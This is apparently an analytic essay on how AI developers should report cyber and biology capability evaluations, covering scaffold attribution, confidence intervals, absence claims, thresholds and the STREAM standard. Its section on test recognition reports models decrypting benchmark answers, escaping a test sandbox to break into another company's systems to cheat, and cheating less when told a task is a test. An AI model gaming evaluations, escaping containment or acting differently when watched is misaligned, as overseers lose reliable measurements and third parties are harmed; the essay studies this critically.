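
A developer claiming that a model would help attackers should report the total spending, including failed attempts, and the number of attempts and successes for each target. It should also describe how it tested for success, which of the target's usual protections were on, and how much help people gave the model. Precision matters less if the test was automatic and ran on a private copy of the target. If the claim extends to live networks, the developer should report how often an attempt would have exposed the attacker, or state that it did not measure this.

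A developer who claims that a model helps defenders should report the hours that reviewers and maintainers spent, the number of candidates before and after removing duplicates, and the number confirmed and by whom. Pesoli and colleagues recommend reporting most of these figures, along with the effort that went into the scaffold, the software around the model.

| Figure | Claim about attackers | Claim about defenders |
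|---|---|---|
| Total runs and computing cost, including failures | needed | needed |
| Success per attempt on each target | needed | useful for planning repeat searches |
| Method of testing and protections switched on | needed | needed if the developer calls flaws exploitable |
| Risk of exposure per attempt | needed for live attacks | not needed |
| Candidates, duplicates and confirmed findings | needed if people did the sorting | needed |
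| Hours spent by reviewers | needed if people helped the model | needed |
| Hours spent by maintainers | not needed | needed, at least as an estimate |

Most of these figures should be easy to collect. A developer's billing records show the runs and tokens, and Anthropic presumably knows what it has paid its six security firms. Maintainers' hours are harder to collect, and asking overworked volunteers to keep timesheets would add to their workload. A developer could instead ask a few projects to estimate how long they spent on a small random sample of reports, and publish the answers as a range, as Stenberg did for curl.

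## Whether the model or the system around it deserves the credit

When a search finds a flaw, the model is only part of the reason. People also chose which software to search, built the scaffold that gives the model its tools and filters its reports, and decided how much to spend. A success rate measures that whole combination, but an announcement usually names only the model. Readers then can't tell whether another model would have done as well in the same scaffold.

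Anthropic was more open than most about the system around its model. In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues described the scaffold they used with Mythos. But the company's claim was about the model, and within two weeks two security companies had tested whether other models could find the same flaws.

### Small models and isolated code

The first of the two was Aisle, whose business is an AI system that finds and repairs software flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Aisle's founder, Stanislav Fort, took two flaws from Anthropic's announcement and gave other models only the relevant code, with some explanation of its purpose. Each model answered in a single reply, without tools.

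One flaw, a missing length check in the operating system FreeBSD, let an attacker take full control of a machine over the network. All eight models detected it, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. The other, the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, is much subtler. Only GPT-OSS-120b reconstructed it completely, though Kimi K2 came close. Qwen3 32B labeled the code robust, even though the prompt had hinted at the kind of arithmetic error involved.

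Fort concluded that a company's advantage in this field comes from "the system, not the model". The conclusion suits Aisle, which sells a system and can use anyone's models in it, just as the opposite one would suit Anthropic.

After Fort published these results, a reader pointed out that one of the models still reported a vulnerability when given the repaired FreeBSD function. On 9 April, Fort added a test of six models, with three runs on each version of the code.

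| Model | Flagged the flawed version | Wrongly flagged the repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Total | 18 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

The last three models gave the same answer for the flawed and repaired code, so their perfect detection rate doesn't show whether they could recognise the flaw. Other tests with patched functions have also found that repaired code is unusually hard to recognise as safe, but the result still considerably weakens the claim of "eight out of eight". Fort accepted the criticism and argued that it made the surrounding system more important, since something has to catch these errors.

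### The same flaws in whole files

Recognising a flaw in one function is much easier than finding it among thousands of files. Fort acknowledged that the results were an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan, but argued that a good scaffold would narrow the search to small pieces of code anyway. In Fort's test, though, a person who already knew where the flaw was had narrowed the search.

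Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes a repeat of the experiment under conditions closer to Anthropic's. Semgrep asked five models to find the vulnerability, first in the whole file and then in the function alone. Each model had eight runs per test. The table counts the runs in which the model's main finding was the right flaw, even if its explanation was incomplete. Semgrep's tallies disagree with each other in two places, where the table gives ranges.

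| Model | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0–4 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 1 | 7–8 | 0 | 7 |

The models succeeded in most runs, but in only 3 in 80 when they had to search the whole file. They did somewhat better than this figure suggests, because in another 18 of the whole-file runs they mentioned the right function but listed a different bug first. A person reading the full reports might have noticed the right function among many false leads.

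Semgrep's test weakens Fort's claim about small models, but it doesn't show that Mythos was better, because neither company tested Mythos. Semgrep also used a plain prompt, while Anthropic's scaffold let Mythos run the program and test suspected flaws. Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight whole-file runs, but that is a small sample. A model that finds the flaw in 31% of runs would still miss it eight times in a row about 5% of the time. Anthropic made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD but did not report how many examined the file containing the flaw.

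Semgrep also has an interest in the result, because it sells code-scanning software. Its main practical advice was to have conventional software pick out suspicious code before a language model examines it, and it called this finding "not unwelcome to Semgrep". Each company recommends the kind of system it sells, though the two disagree about how much small models can do alone.

### Changing the scaffold and keeping the model

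Fort then built a simple scaffold that doesn't need to know where the flaw is. *System Over Model* describes how the scaffold writes a briefing on every file, asks a model to look for flaws, and has a model question each finding over several rounds. Fort used it to retest three of the models from the earlier test, this time on the whole FreeBSD file. They cleared the repaired version in 8 of 9 runs, up from 5 of 9, which removed most of the false alarms. But they detected the flaw in only 6 of 9 runs, down from 9 of 9, although the longer file may account for part of that drop.

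Fort also ran the scaffold on the entire FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files. Hundreds of findings passed its checks, and Fort reviewed only the 30 to 40 that ranked highest. Fort found that "a number of these" were real, and FreeBSD's maintainer for that code confirmed at least one. This is good evidence that a cheap model can find new bugs without a person pointing to them. But Fort did not give the number, so readers can't calculate the precision. The stated cost of under $100 also covers only computing, not review.

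An outside test suggests that precision was low. In *System Over Model, Tested*, the security blogger clearbluejar ran Fort's scaffold on about 50 FreeBSD files with the model Gemma 4 31B. Of 157 candidates, 30 passed the scaffold's checks, and only one was a real defect. It was not the flaw from Anthropic's announcement, which the model dismissed in this run but found in all 17 repeat runs on the same file. The blogger, who sells a course on building such systems, then had the same model check whether an attacker could reach each suspected flaw, which cut the 30 findings to five. The post does not state whether the real defect was among those five, so the shorter list is not necessarily better.

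In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment in which they removed parts of the scaffold. They planted nine vulnerabilities of different types in a program of about 550 lines. Their model, with 1.2 billion parameters, was small enough to run on a laptop. The full pipeline also contained fixed text patterns for spotting risky code, handmade inputs likely to crash the program, and AddressSanitizer to detect the crashes.

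| Configuration | Vulnerabilities found, of 9 |
|---|---|
| Full pipeline | 9 |
| Without the handcrafted parts, counting flawed lines the model cited | 2 |
| Without the handcrafted parts, counting crashes the model caused | 0 |

The text patterns and handmade inputs accounted for seven of the nine vulnerabilities. The pipeline attributed one to the model, but another component had also found it. An announcement that a 1.2-billion-parameter model had found every vulnerability would therefore have been badly misleading. The model might have added nothing, but the researchers did not run the pipeline without a model, which would have been the most direct measure of its contribution.

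The score of 9 out of 9 is an unreliable measure of the pipeline, because Riegler and colleagues improved it over five versions while testing it on the same nine flaws. They acknowledge this and base their argument on the gap between configurations. They also tested only one size of model, so the experiment can't show how much a scaffold matters with a stronger model.

Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, tested that with four models on a real program whose flaws were not yet public. They compared a minimal prompt with a detailed one that listed types of vulnerability and advised on avoiding false alarms. A third setup added a map of how the program's functions connect. The table gives the average number of confirmed security flaws over two runs.

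| Model | Minimal prompt | Detailed prompt | Detailed prompt and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.0 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 |

GPT-5.5 found 2.6 times as many flaws as GLM-5.1 with the minimal prompt, but only 1.2 times as many with the detailed prompt. A developer who wanted to advertise a large lead could choose the minimal prompt. GLM-5.1 improved with the detailed prompt, but its share of false or unresolved reports rose from 13% to 28%, and the cost of a run rose from about $13 to $71. Composer-2.5 overtook GPT-5.5 with the detailed prompt, but results vary so much between runs that this could be chance.

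The scaffold mattered least for the strongest model, so the extreme result from the 1.2-billion-parameter model probably doesn't apply to models like Mythos. But this experiment varied only the prompt and the information supplied. Every setup used the same first stage to pick out suspicious files and the same later checks.

### The comparisons a claim needs

To show that a new model is responsible for a result, a developer has to change the model and keep everything else the same. Anthropic did this in its test on roughly 7,000 entry points to open-source programs. According to Carlini and colleagues, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each produced about 250 to 275 crashes in the two least severe categories, while Mythos produced 595. Mythos had a far greater advantage in turning flaws into attacks, since it was the only model that took full control of any program.

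On a benchmark of 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine V8, Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview exploited 21 to run an attacker's code. The only other model to succeed did so with two, and only in a proprietary scaffold. Fort did not test whether small models could build working exploits, and accepts that this may depend more on having a frontier model. The model probably deserves most of the credit for Mythos's exploits, but the case for giving the scaffold some of the credit is stronger for finding flaws.

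If the question is whether to restrict access to a model, the model should be compared with the tools an attacker can already get, rather than with its predecessor. Mythos Preview completed the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10, according to figures cited by Riegler and colleagues. Ten attempts are too few to tell the models apart, so this test gives little reason to treat Mythos as unique. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale on which a jailbreak scores zero if a publicly available tool gives an equivalent result in an equivalent scaffold, within a reasonable time and without extra expert help.

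| What the developer compares | What it shows |
|---|---|
| New and previous model, in the same scaffold | What the new model adds |
| The same model in a minimal and a full scaffold | What the scaffold adds |
| The full scaffold with and without the model | Whether the model was needed |
| The new system and the best existing tools | What an attacker or defender gains |

Each comparison should use the same targets and the same budget. If one model costs more per run, giving both the same number of runs gives it a larger budget. Suppose an expensive model finds a flaw in 20% of its runs, and a model that costs a tenth as much per run finds it in 3%. Ten runs of the cheaper model cost the same as one run of the expensive model and have a 26% chance of finding the flaw at least once. The extra runs also produce more reports to check, so the budget should include the cost of checking them.

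Comparing models in the same scaffold can also be unfair if its builders tuned it for one of them. A developer who compares a new model with an old one should ideally test both in a shared scaffold and then each in the best scaffold available for it. *SWE-Test*, a benchmark for vulnerability discovery, sensibly treats each pairing of model and scaffold as a separate entry.

### Two tests on the same patients

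Medical researchers face the same problem when they ask which of two tests is better. If one hospital tries the first test and another hospital the second, a difference in accuracy may come from the patients rather than the tests. *Systematic reviews and meta-analyses addressing comparative test accuracy questions* describes the ideal as giving both tests to the same patients and judging the results against the same reference standard. For software, that means running both systems on the same version of the code and having the same judge assess their reports.

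Researchers should then report how the results overlap. Suppose an old model finds 60 of 100 known flaws and a new one finds 70. If the new model found the same 60 and ten more, chance alone would produce a result this one-sided only about once in 500 comparisons. But if, with the same totals, the new model found 30 flaws that the old one missed and missed 20 that the old one found, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in five. In that case, a defender would also benefit from running both models, since together they find 90 flaws.

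In a comparison of 24 combinations of model and software, Galea Curmi and Wilde confirmed 265 security flaws. The best combination found 160 of them over two runs. Thirty-eight of the flaws were each found by only one model. A single run typically found 68% to 91% of the flaws that the same model found in two runs, so some of the apparent difference between models is variation between runs.

Medical articles that compare tests seldom report how the results overlap. Vali, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting of test comparisons in diagnostic accuracy studies*, examined 100 such articles. In 90 of them, at least some patients had more than one test, but only nine of those 90 included a table showing how the tests' results overlapped. Only three of the 100 gave a confidence interval for the comparison. STARD has no specific instructions for comparing tests, so a standard for AI claims would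 lack them too if it copied STARD's checklist.

### What to disclose about the scaffold

A developer should state the exact model, the instructions it received, the tools it could use, how the scaffold chose which code to examine and how it filtered the reports. It should also state what people contributed, including any hints about the location or type of the flaws. Carlini and colleagues covered most of this in a few paragraphs, so a developer can do it without publishing its software. A developer that has not run a comparison with another model or with existing tools should say so and attribute the result to the whole system.

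A report also needs to list the targets used in developing the scaffold. An early version of Riegler and colleagues' software scored 100% because it read the names of the vulnerabilities from comments in the program's source code. They corrected the error, but a reader who saw only the final score could not have noticed it.

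## Scores, thresholds and claims that a capability is absent

Many claims about dangerous capabilities are scores on a fixed set of tasks, or judgments that a model stays below some level of risk. Deciding what counts as a success is usually easier for these claims than for vulnerability reports, because the testers designed the tasks. It is harder to tell whether the result would hold with more attempts, different tasks or a more determined tester.

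### Three successes in ten attempts

In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that the attack would take people 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

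Ten attempts leave a lot of room for luck. If a model succeeds in a share *p* of *n* independent attempts, the standard error of that share is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the standard error is 14.5 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 58%. Wilson's method, which is more accurate for small samples, gives 11% to 60%. AISI would have needed about 80 attempts to narrow the interval to 10 percentage points either way.

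One success is enough to show that the model can complete the attack, so the wide interval doesn't weaken AISI's main claim. The interval's width matters more in comparisons between models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint (a later version of the same model) completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts in May. The observed success rate doubled, but the interval for 6 of 10 runs from 31% to 83%, and if the two versions were equally good, chance would still produce a gap this large more than a third of the time. The same caution applies to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, one more than in the figures cited by Riegler and colleagues.

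AISI also reported how far the failed attempts got. Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and the next best model, Opus 4.6, completed 16. The average includes partial progress, which a count of full successes leaves out, though the steps are probably not equally hard.

The simulated network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm, so the success rates don't measure how often a real attack would be detected. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has access to the network, and said it could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

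### When a hundred attempts count as twenty

AISI also gave Mythos Preview capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text. It succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level tasks, with about five runs per task. AISI did not state how many expert tasks there were, but if there were 20, the model would have made about 100 attempts.

The formula above would then give a standard error of 4.4 points. But it assumes that the attempts are independent, and a model that solves a task once will often solve it again. With *m* runs per task and a correlation *ρ* between runs on the same task, the standard error grows by a factor of

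√(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

| Correlation between runs on the same task | Equivalent number of independent attempts | 95% interval for a score of 73% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 64–82% |
| 0.5 | 33 | 58–88% |
| 1 | 20 | 54–92% |

In the last row the model either always solves a task or never does, so repeating a task adds no information. Results on different tasks can also be correlated, for example if the tasks involve the same program or depend on the same trick. A benchmark with 50 tasks built around five tricks may be little better than one with five tasks. Repeated runs are still useful for measuring how reliable the model is on each task, but only a wider variety of tasks can show how it would do on new ones.

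AISI allowed for this in a separate analysis of how long a task models can complete. It drew a random sample of tasks, then a random sample of the runs within each, and recalculated the result. It repeated this 1,000 times and used the spread of the results to estimate the uncertainty. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six in every run, but six out of six is compatible with a true success rate as low as 61% on tasks of that kind.

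Chance affects the score less in a large benchmark, so the scoring rules matter more. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on 898 repaired vulnerabilities in which Mythos Preview had two hours to attack each one. It succeeded on 157, or 17%, with an interval of about 15% to 20%. Counting attacks that used another flaw in the same program raises the total to 226, or 25%, well outside that interval. The testers had switched off some of the usual security protections, so neither figure is a success rate against software as people actually run it.

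The same account includes a benchmark with only 12 tasks, in which models steal simulated money from smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. The score is the total amount stolen, using the best of eight tries. Mythos Preview stole $35 million, $15 million more than the next model, largely because it was the only one to exploit all 12 contracts. One valuable contract can decide the ranking with a score like this. Cheng and colleagues did report a 90% interval and the number of tries, which gives readers some warning.

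### Comparing the score with what people can do

A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the tasks are for people. AISI therefore rates each task in its narrower tests by the time a human expert would need. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used estimates for the rest. It uses these times to calculate the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In February 2026 AISI estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then considerably exceeded that trend.

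If the human times were all double their true values, every model's figure would be doubled too, but the doubling time would stay the same. Errors that affected only the long tasks would distort the trend as well as the figures. Such errors are a real possibility because the longest tasks have the fewest measured human times.

For weapons, the more useful baseline is what people can achieve without the model. CSIS recommends comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can each do with and without it, because a model that fills a gap in a novice's knowledge may teach an expert nothing.

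### When every attempt fails

A developer who wants to show that a model lacks an ability will usually point to failures. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that remains plausible, at a one-sided 95% confidence level, is the one that brings this chance down to 5%:

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible success rate |
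|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Ten failures therefore can't rule out that a model succeeds a quarter of the time. Even the last row offers limited reassurance if an attacker can keep trying, because at a success rate of 1%, another 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

These limits account only for chance, not for a poor test setup. Elicitation is the effort testers make to draw out a model's best performance. A claim that a capability is absent depends on elicitation in the same way that ruling out a disease depends on the sensitivity of the medical test.

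AISI's second simulation, "Cooling Tower", includes the kind of technology that runs industrial equipment. Mythos Preview could not complete it in April. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary computer network that came before them. In May the newer checkpoint completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. The model itself had changed, so better elicitation can't explain all of the improvement, but anyone who had treated the April failure as evidence of a lasting limit would have been wrong within about a month.

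A small budget can have the same effect. In its tests of task length, AISI normally allows 2.5 million tokens per task. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time but was less reliable on the sixth, which it solved on every attempt once the limit was removed. AISI keeps the limit so that it can compare new models with old ones, and acknowledges that the resulting scores understate what the models can do. The limit is sensible for measuring a trend, but a developer shouldn't use such a score to claim that an ability is absent. In the network simulations, AISI allowed 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit.

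A claim that a capability is absent should come with the number of attempts, the budget for each, and whether performance was still rising when the budget ran out. The developer should also describe the tools it gave the model and how long people spent improving the setup. It should say whether it switched off the model's safeguards for the test, because a model may refuse a task that it is able to do.

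The wording of a claim should match the evidence. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote that it was uncertain but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2, a successor released in November, could fully automate AI research. It also disclosed that it had relied on access to the model and some information from Anthropic, and that Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it. Even readers who disagree with the judgment know how confident METR was and what it based the judgment on.

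### Models that recognise the test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently from how it would in ordinary use. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that models now tell the two apart more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

Recognizing a test can also raise a model's score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, and decrypted the answers. In July 2026, according to CSIS, OpenAI's models escaped from their isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat. This invalidated their test scores, but the break-in was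 itself strong evidence of a dangerous ability.

Evidence about the opposite effect is more tentative. The LessWrong user peralice (2026) describes an experiment that took a couple of days in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. Models were given tasks that tempted them to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the instructions began with a line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment measured willingness to cheat and doesn't show that the model would hide a skill. But if a single sentence can change one kind of behaviour this much, testers should check whether it changes others.

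Anthropic measures whether models recognise that they are being tested in its behavioural audits, where investigators look at a model's internal activity as well as its answers. LessWrong user cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 scored high enough to suggest that awareness of a test had influenced a real choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The company gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

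A developer who claims that a capability is absent should report how often the model appeared to recognise that it was being tested, and the method used to check. The developer could also run the same tasks with and without an explicit statement that they are a test, as peralice did, and publish both scores. This comparison would not detect recognition that the model never reveals, but it requires only some extra runs.

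### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the best public example of the difference between failing to find an effect and having evidence that there is none. The study randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either language models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). For eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked without scientific instruction on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

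The researchers registered their main measure in advance as whether a participant completed the three central tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus). The staff assessing the samples did not know which group each sample came from. Four of the 77 participants with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

The ratio of these two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. That interval runs from the models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to raising it from 6.6% to about 17%. The finding of "no significant difference" therefore does not rule out either effect, or any effect between them.

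The interval is so wide because only nine people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rate they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They would have needed roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as they had, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13%.

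Other results from the trial suggest that the models helped a little. Of the participants with models, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. Combining all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the registered one. Even so, it makes a very large benefit unlikely for similar people using the same models.

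The trial is much weaker evidence about other people and newer models. Participants had four hours of training in how to use a language model, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for it to analyse. The models often gave them wrong DNA sequences. Nobody could attempt to produce a virus before succeeding with the cells, so, as in "Cooling Tower", an early failure could also hide a later ability. Hong and colleagues caution against using the trial to estimate the worst case.

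### A biology threshold without a number

STARD's question about whether researchers fixed their cut-offs in advance also applies to claims that a capability is absent. A developer that sees the scores first can set the danger threshold just above them.

Anthropic's biology thresholds show how hard this is to avoid. Under the definitions in its model report on Mythos 5.1, a model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could functionally replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. The table shows Anthropic's successive decisions in 2026, all of which placed the model below CB-2.

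| Model | How Anthropic described or supported the decision |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" |
| Mythos 5.1 | Held "with some uncertainty" |
| Opus 5.5 | No improvement on several weaknesses that had disqualified Mythos 5.1 |
| Mythos 5.2 | Low feasibility scores and persistent failures of judgment in expert trials |

The first description is from Anthropic's report on Mythos 5, and the third is from its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5. The threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons also changed during the year, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the updated version. Anyone comparing these decisions therefore needs to know which version applied to each.

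In November, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quoted some of the evidence behind the latest decision. Expert teams had used Mythos 5.2 to work on test scenarios. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how novel its ideas were. But graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. Thirteen of 16 participants in one scenario, and 14 of 16 in another, thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2.

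Mowshowitz agreed that the model was below CB-2 but wanted to know what number would have put it above. The low feasibility scores support Anthropic's decision, but without a stated limit, the 15 days could become 30 with the next model and the company could again call the improvement modest. The participants' opinions are also weak evidence. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, people without models became more convinced over the weeks that models would have helped them, while people who had them became less convinced.

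Anthropic could reasonably object that any threshold would be partly arbitrary, because nobody knows what score on such a test corresponds to a real ability to develop a novel weapon. Medical researchers have the same difficulty with new tests, and STARD lets them explore different cut-offs as long as they report that they did. A developer could name a provisional limit before testing begins, such as a feasibility score of 7 from graders who don't know which model a team used. If it later decided to ignore the result, it could explain why. In the Opus 5.5 decision, Anthropic partly followed this approach by judging the new model against weaknesses it had already identified in an earlier one.

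Outsiders can also dispute whether a model has crossed a numerical threshold. For the automation of AI research, Anthropic compared its measurements with a doubling in the pace of development and found no sustained doubling attributable to AI. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in November that the pace had increased about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz argued from this estimate that Mythos 5.2 should have crossed the threshold.

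## What existing AI reporting standards and laws require

Mowshowitz wanted to know what result would have put Mythos 5.2 above Anthropic's higher biology threshold. "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports" (STREAM), published in August 2025, already calls for developers to answer that kind of question in their model reports. It is probably the closest thing AI has to STARD.

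### The 28 criteria

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) presents the standard. Its eight authors include researchers from METR, Stanford University, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute GovAI. Three of them each wrote a draft, building on an earlier checklist by co-author Luca Righetti. The team merged the drafts and revised the result after comments from 23 outside experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people tested a nearly final version on two real model reports, which led to further wording changes.

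| Group | Criteria | What the developer reports |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which danger each test is about; what scores would show that an ability is present or absent; a sample question and answer |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | Number and type of questions; who wrote the answer key; who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed |
| Elicitation | 3 | Model version; active safeguards; prompts, tools and limits on tokens or time |
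| Performance | 3 | Average or best scores; uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | How well people did and who they were, or another comparison and the reason for using it |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion; what would have changed it; forecasts; time for review; disagreements |

A single test normally has to meet at most 23 of the 28 criteria, because three of the grading criteria apply only when people grade the answers and three others only when a model does. The baseline criteria are also split into two alternative sets.

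Each criterion has a minimum requirement and a fuller one. A model report gets half a point if it contains everything in the minimum, and a full point if it also contains all or most of the rest. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion.

One criterion is "Does the report state the length of time allowed for interpreting results before deployment?" A general statement meets the minimum, but full credit requires a rough figure, such as a number of days. The criterion exists because some companies have given their safety teams only days or hours to consider the results before a release.

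Another question is "Does the report give uncertainty measures, and specify the number of evaluation runs conducted?" The minimum, which earns half a point, is a measure of uncertainty such as a confidence interval. Full credit also requires the number of runs. A developer who wrote "30%, with a 95% interval of 11% to 60%" would therefore get half a point, while one who wrote "3 successes in 10 attempts" would get nothing, although readers can calculate the interval from the second statement. For claims about attacks, where success depends on how often someone can retry, the number of attempts should be part of the minimum.

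STREAM is better on thresholds. For full credit, developers must say which scores would show that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether they chose those scores before running the test. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example in which novices score 60% on a multiple-choice test about laboratory problems. Because the test is much easier than real laboratory work, a model that scores below 60% probably lacks expert skill, but a higher score is only weak evidence that the model has it. Under a separate criterion, developers report what evidence would have changed their overall conclusion about risk, and whether they registered this in advance.

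### What STREAM does not cover

The first version covers only chemistry and biology benchmarks. Trials with human participants, such as the one with 153 novices, raise further questions about recruitment and task design, and McCaslin and colleagues offer only preliminary advice on these.

STREAM predicts that extending its criteria to cybersecurity would be relatively straightforward. That is probably true for benchmarks such as Anthropic's Firefox test, where the testers know how many tasks there are and what counts as success. It would be harder for counts of new flaws in real software, because none of the 28 criteria covers the share of reported flaws that were real, the number missed or the hours people spent checking. These questions are missing because they hardly arise with a benchmark, which comes with an answer key.

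STREAM also gives credit only for information in the model report, so that readers can find all the evidence in one place. This rule is useful, but it leaves out claims made elsewhere. Anthropic's figure of "thousands" of vulnerabilities came from its launch posts, so even a cybersecurity version of STREAM would not have applied to it. The company would also get no credit for the counts on its dashboard unless it repeated them in a model report.

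Like STARD, STREAM covers how a test is reported, not how good the test is. A developer can meet every criterion with a badly designed benchmark, as long as the report lets readers see its flaws.

### Three model reports from spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) was the first published comparison of model reports with STREAM. It covered OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which came out before the standard existed. Reed and colleagues chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed available, so reports from the rest of the industry were probably worse.

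Two researchers independently scored most of the benchmarks, and all three then settled any disagreements, occasionally by majority vote. Only one researcher did the initial scoring for Gemini because time was short. They sent the results to each company's safety team and considered any objections before finalising the scores. All three had helped write STREAM, so they knew the criteria well but were not neutral about whether they were the right ones.

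| Model report | Criteria at least partly met | Confidence intervals on the virology test | Human scores on the virology test |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 on one benchmark, 8 of 22 on another | no | yes |
| Claude Opus 4 | at most 11 of 23 on any benchmark | no | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | at most 5 of 19 on any benchmark | yes | no |

The best of these results are close to the rate for medical articles, which typically report half of STARD's items, but these results also count partly met criteria. The companies' reports were strong on different criteria. All three companies used a version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, but none gave both confidence intervals and human scores for it. Reed and colleagues found that 16 of 23 criteria were at least partly met, and eight fully met, when they took the best example of each from any of the reports. Much of the missing information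 was therefore of a kind that a competitor had already published.

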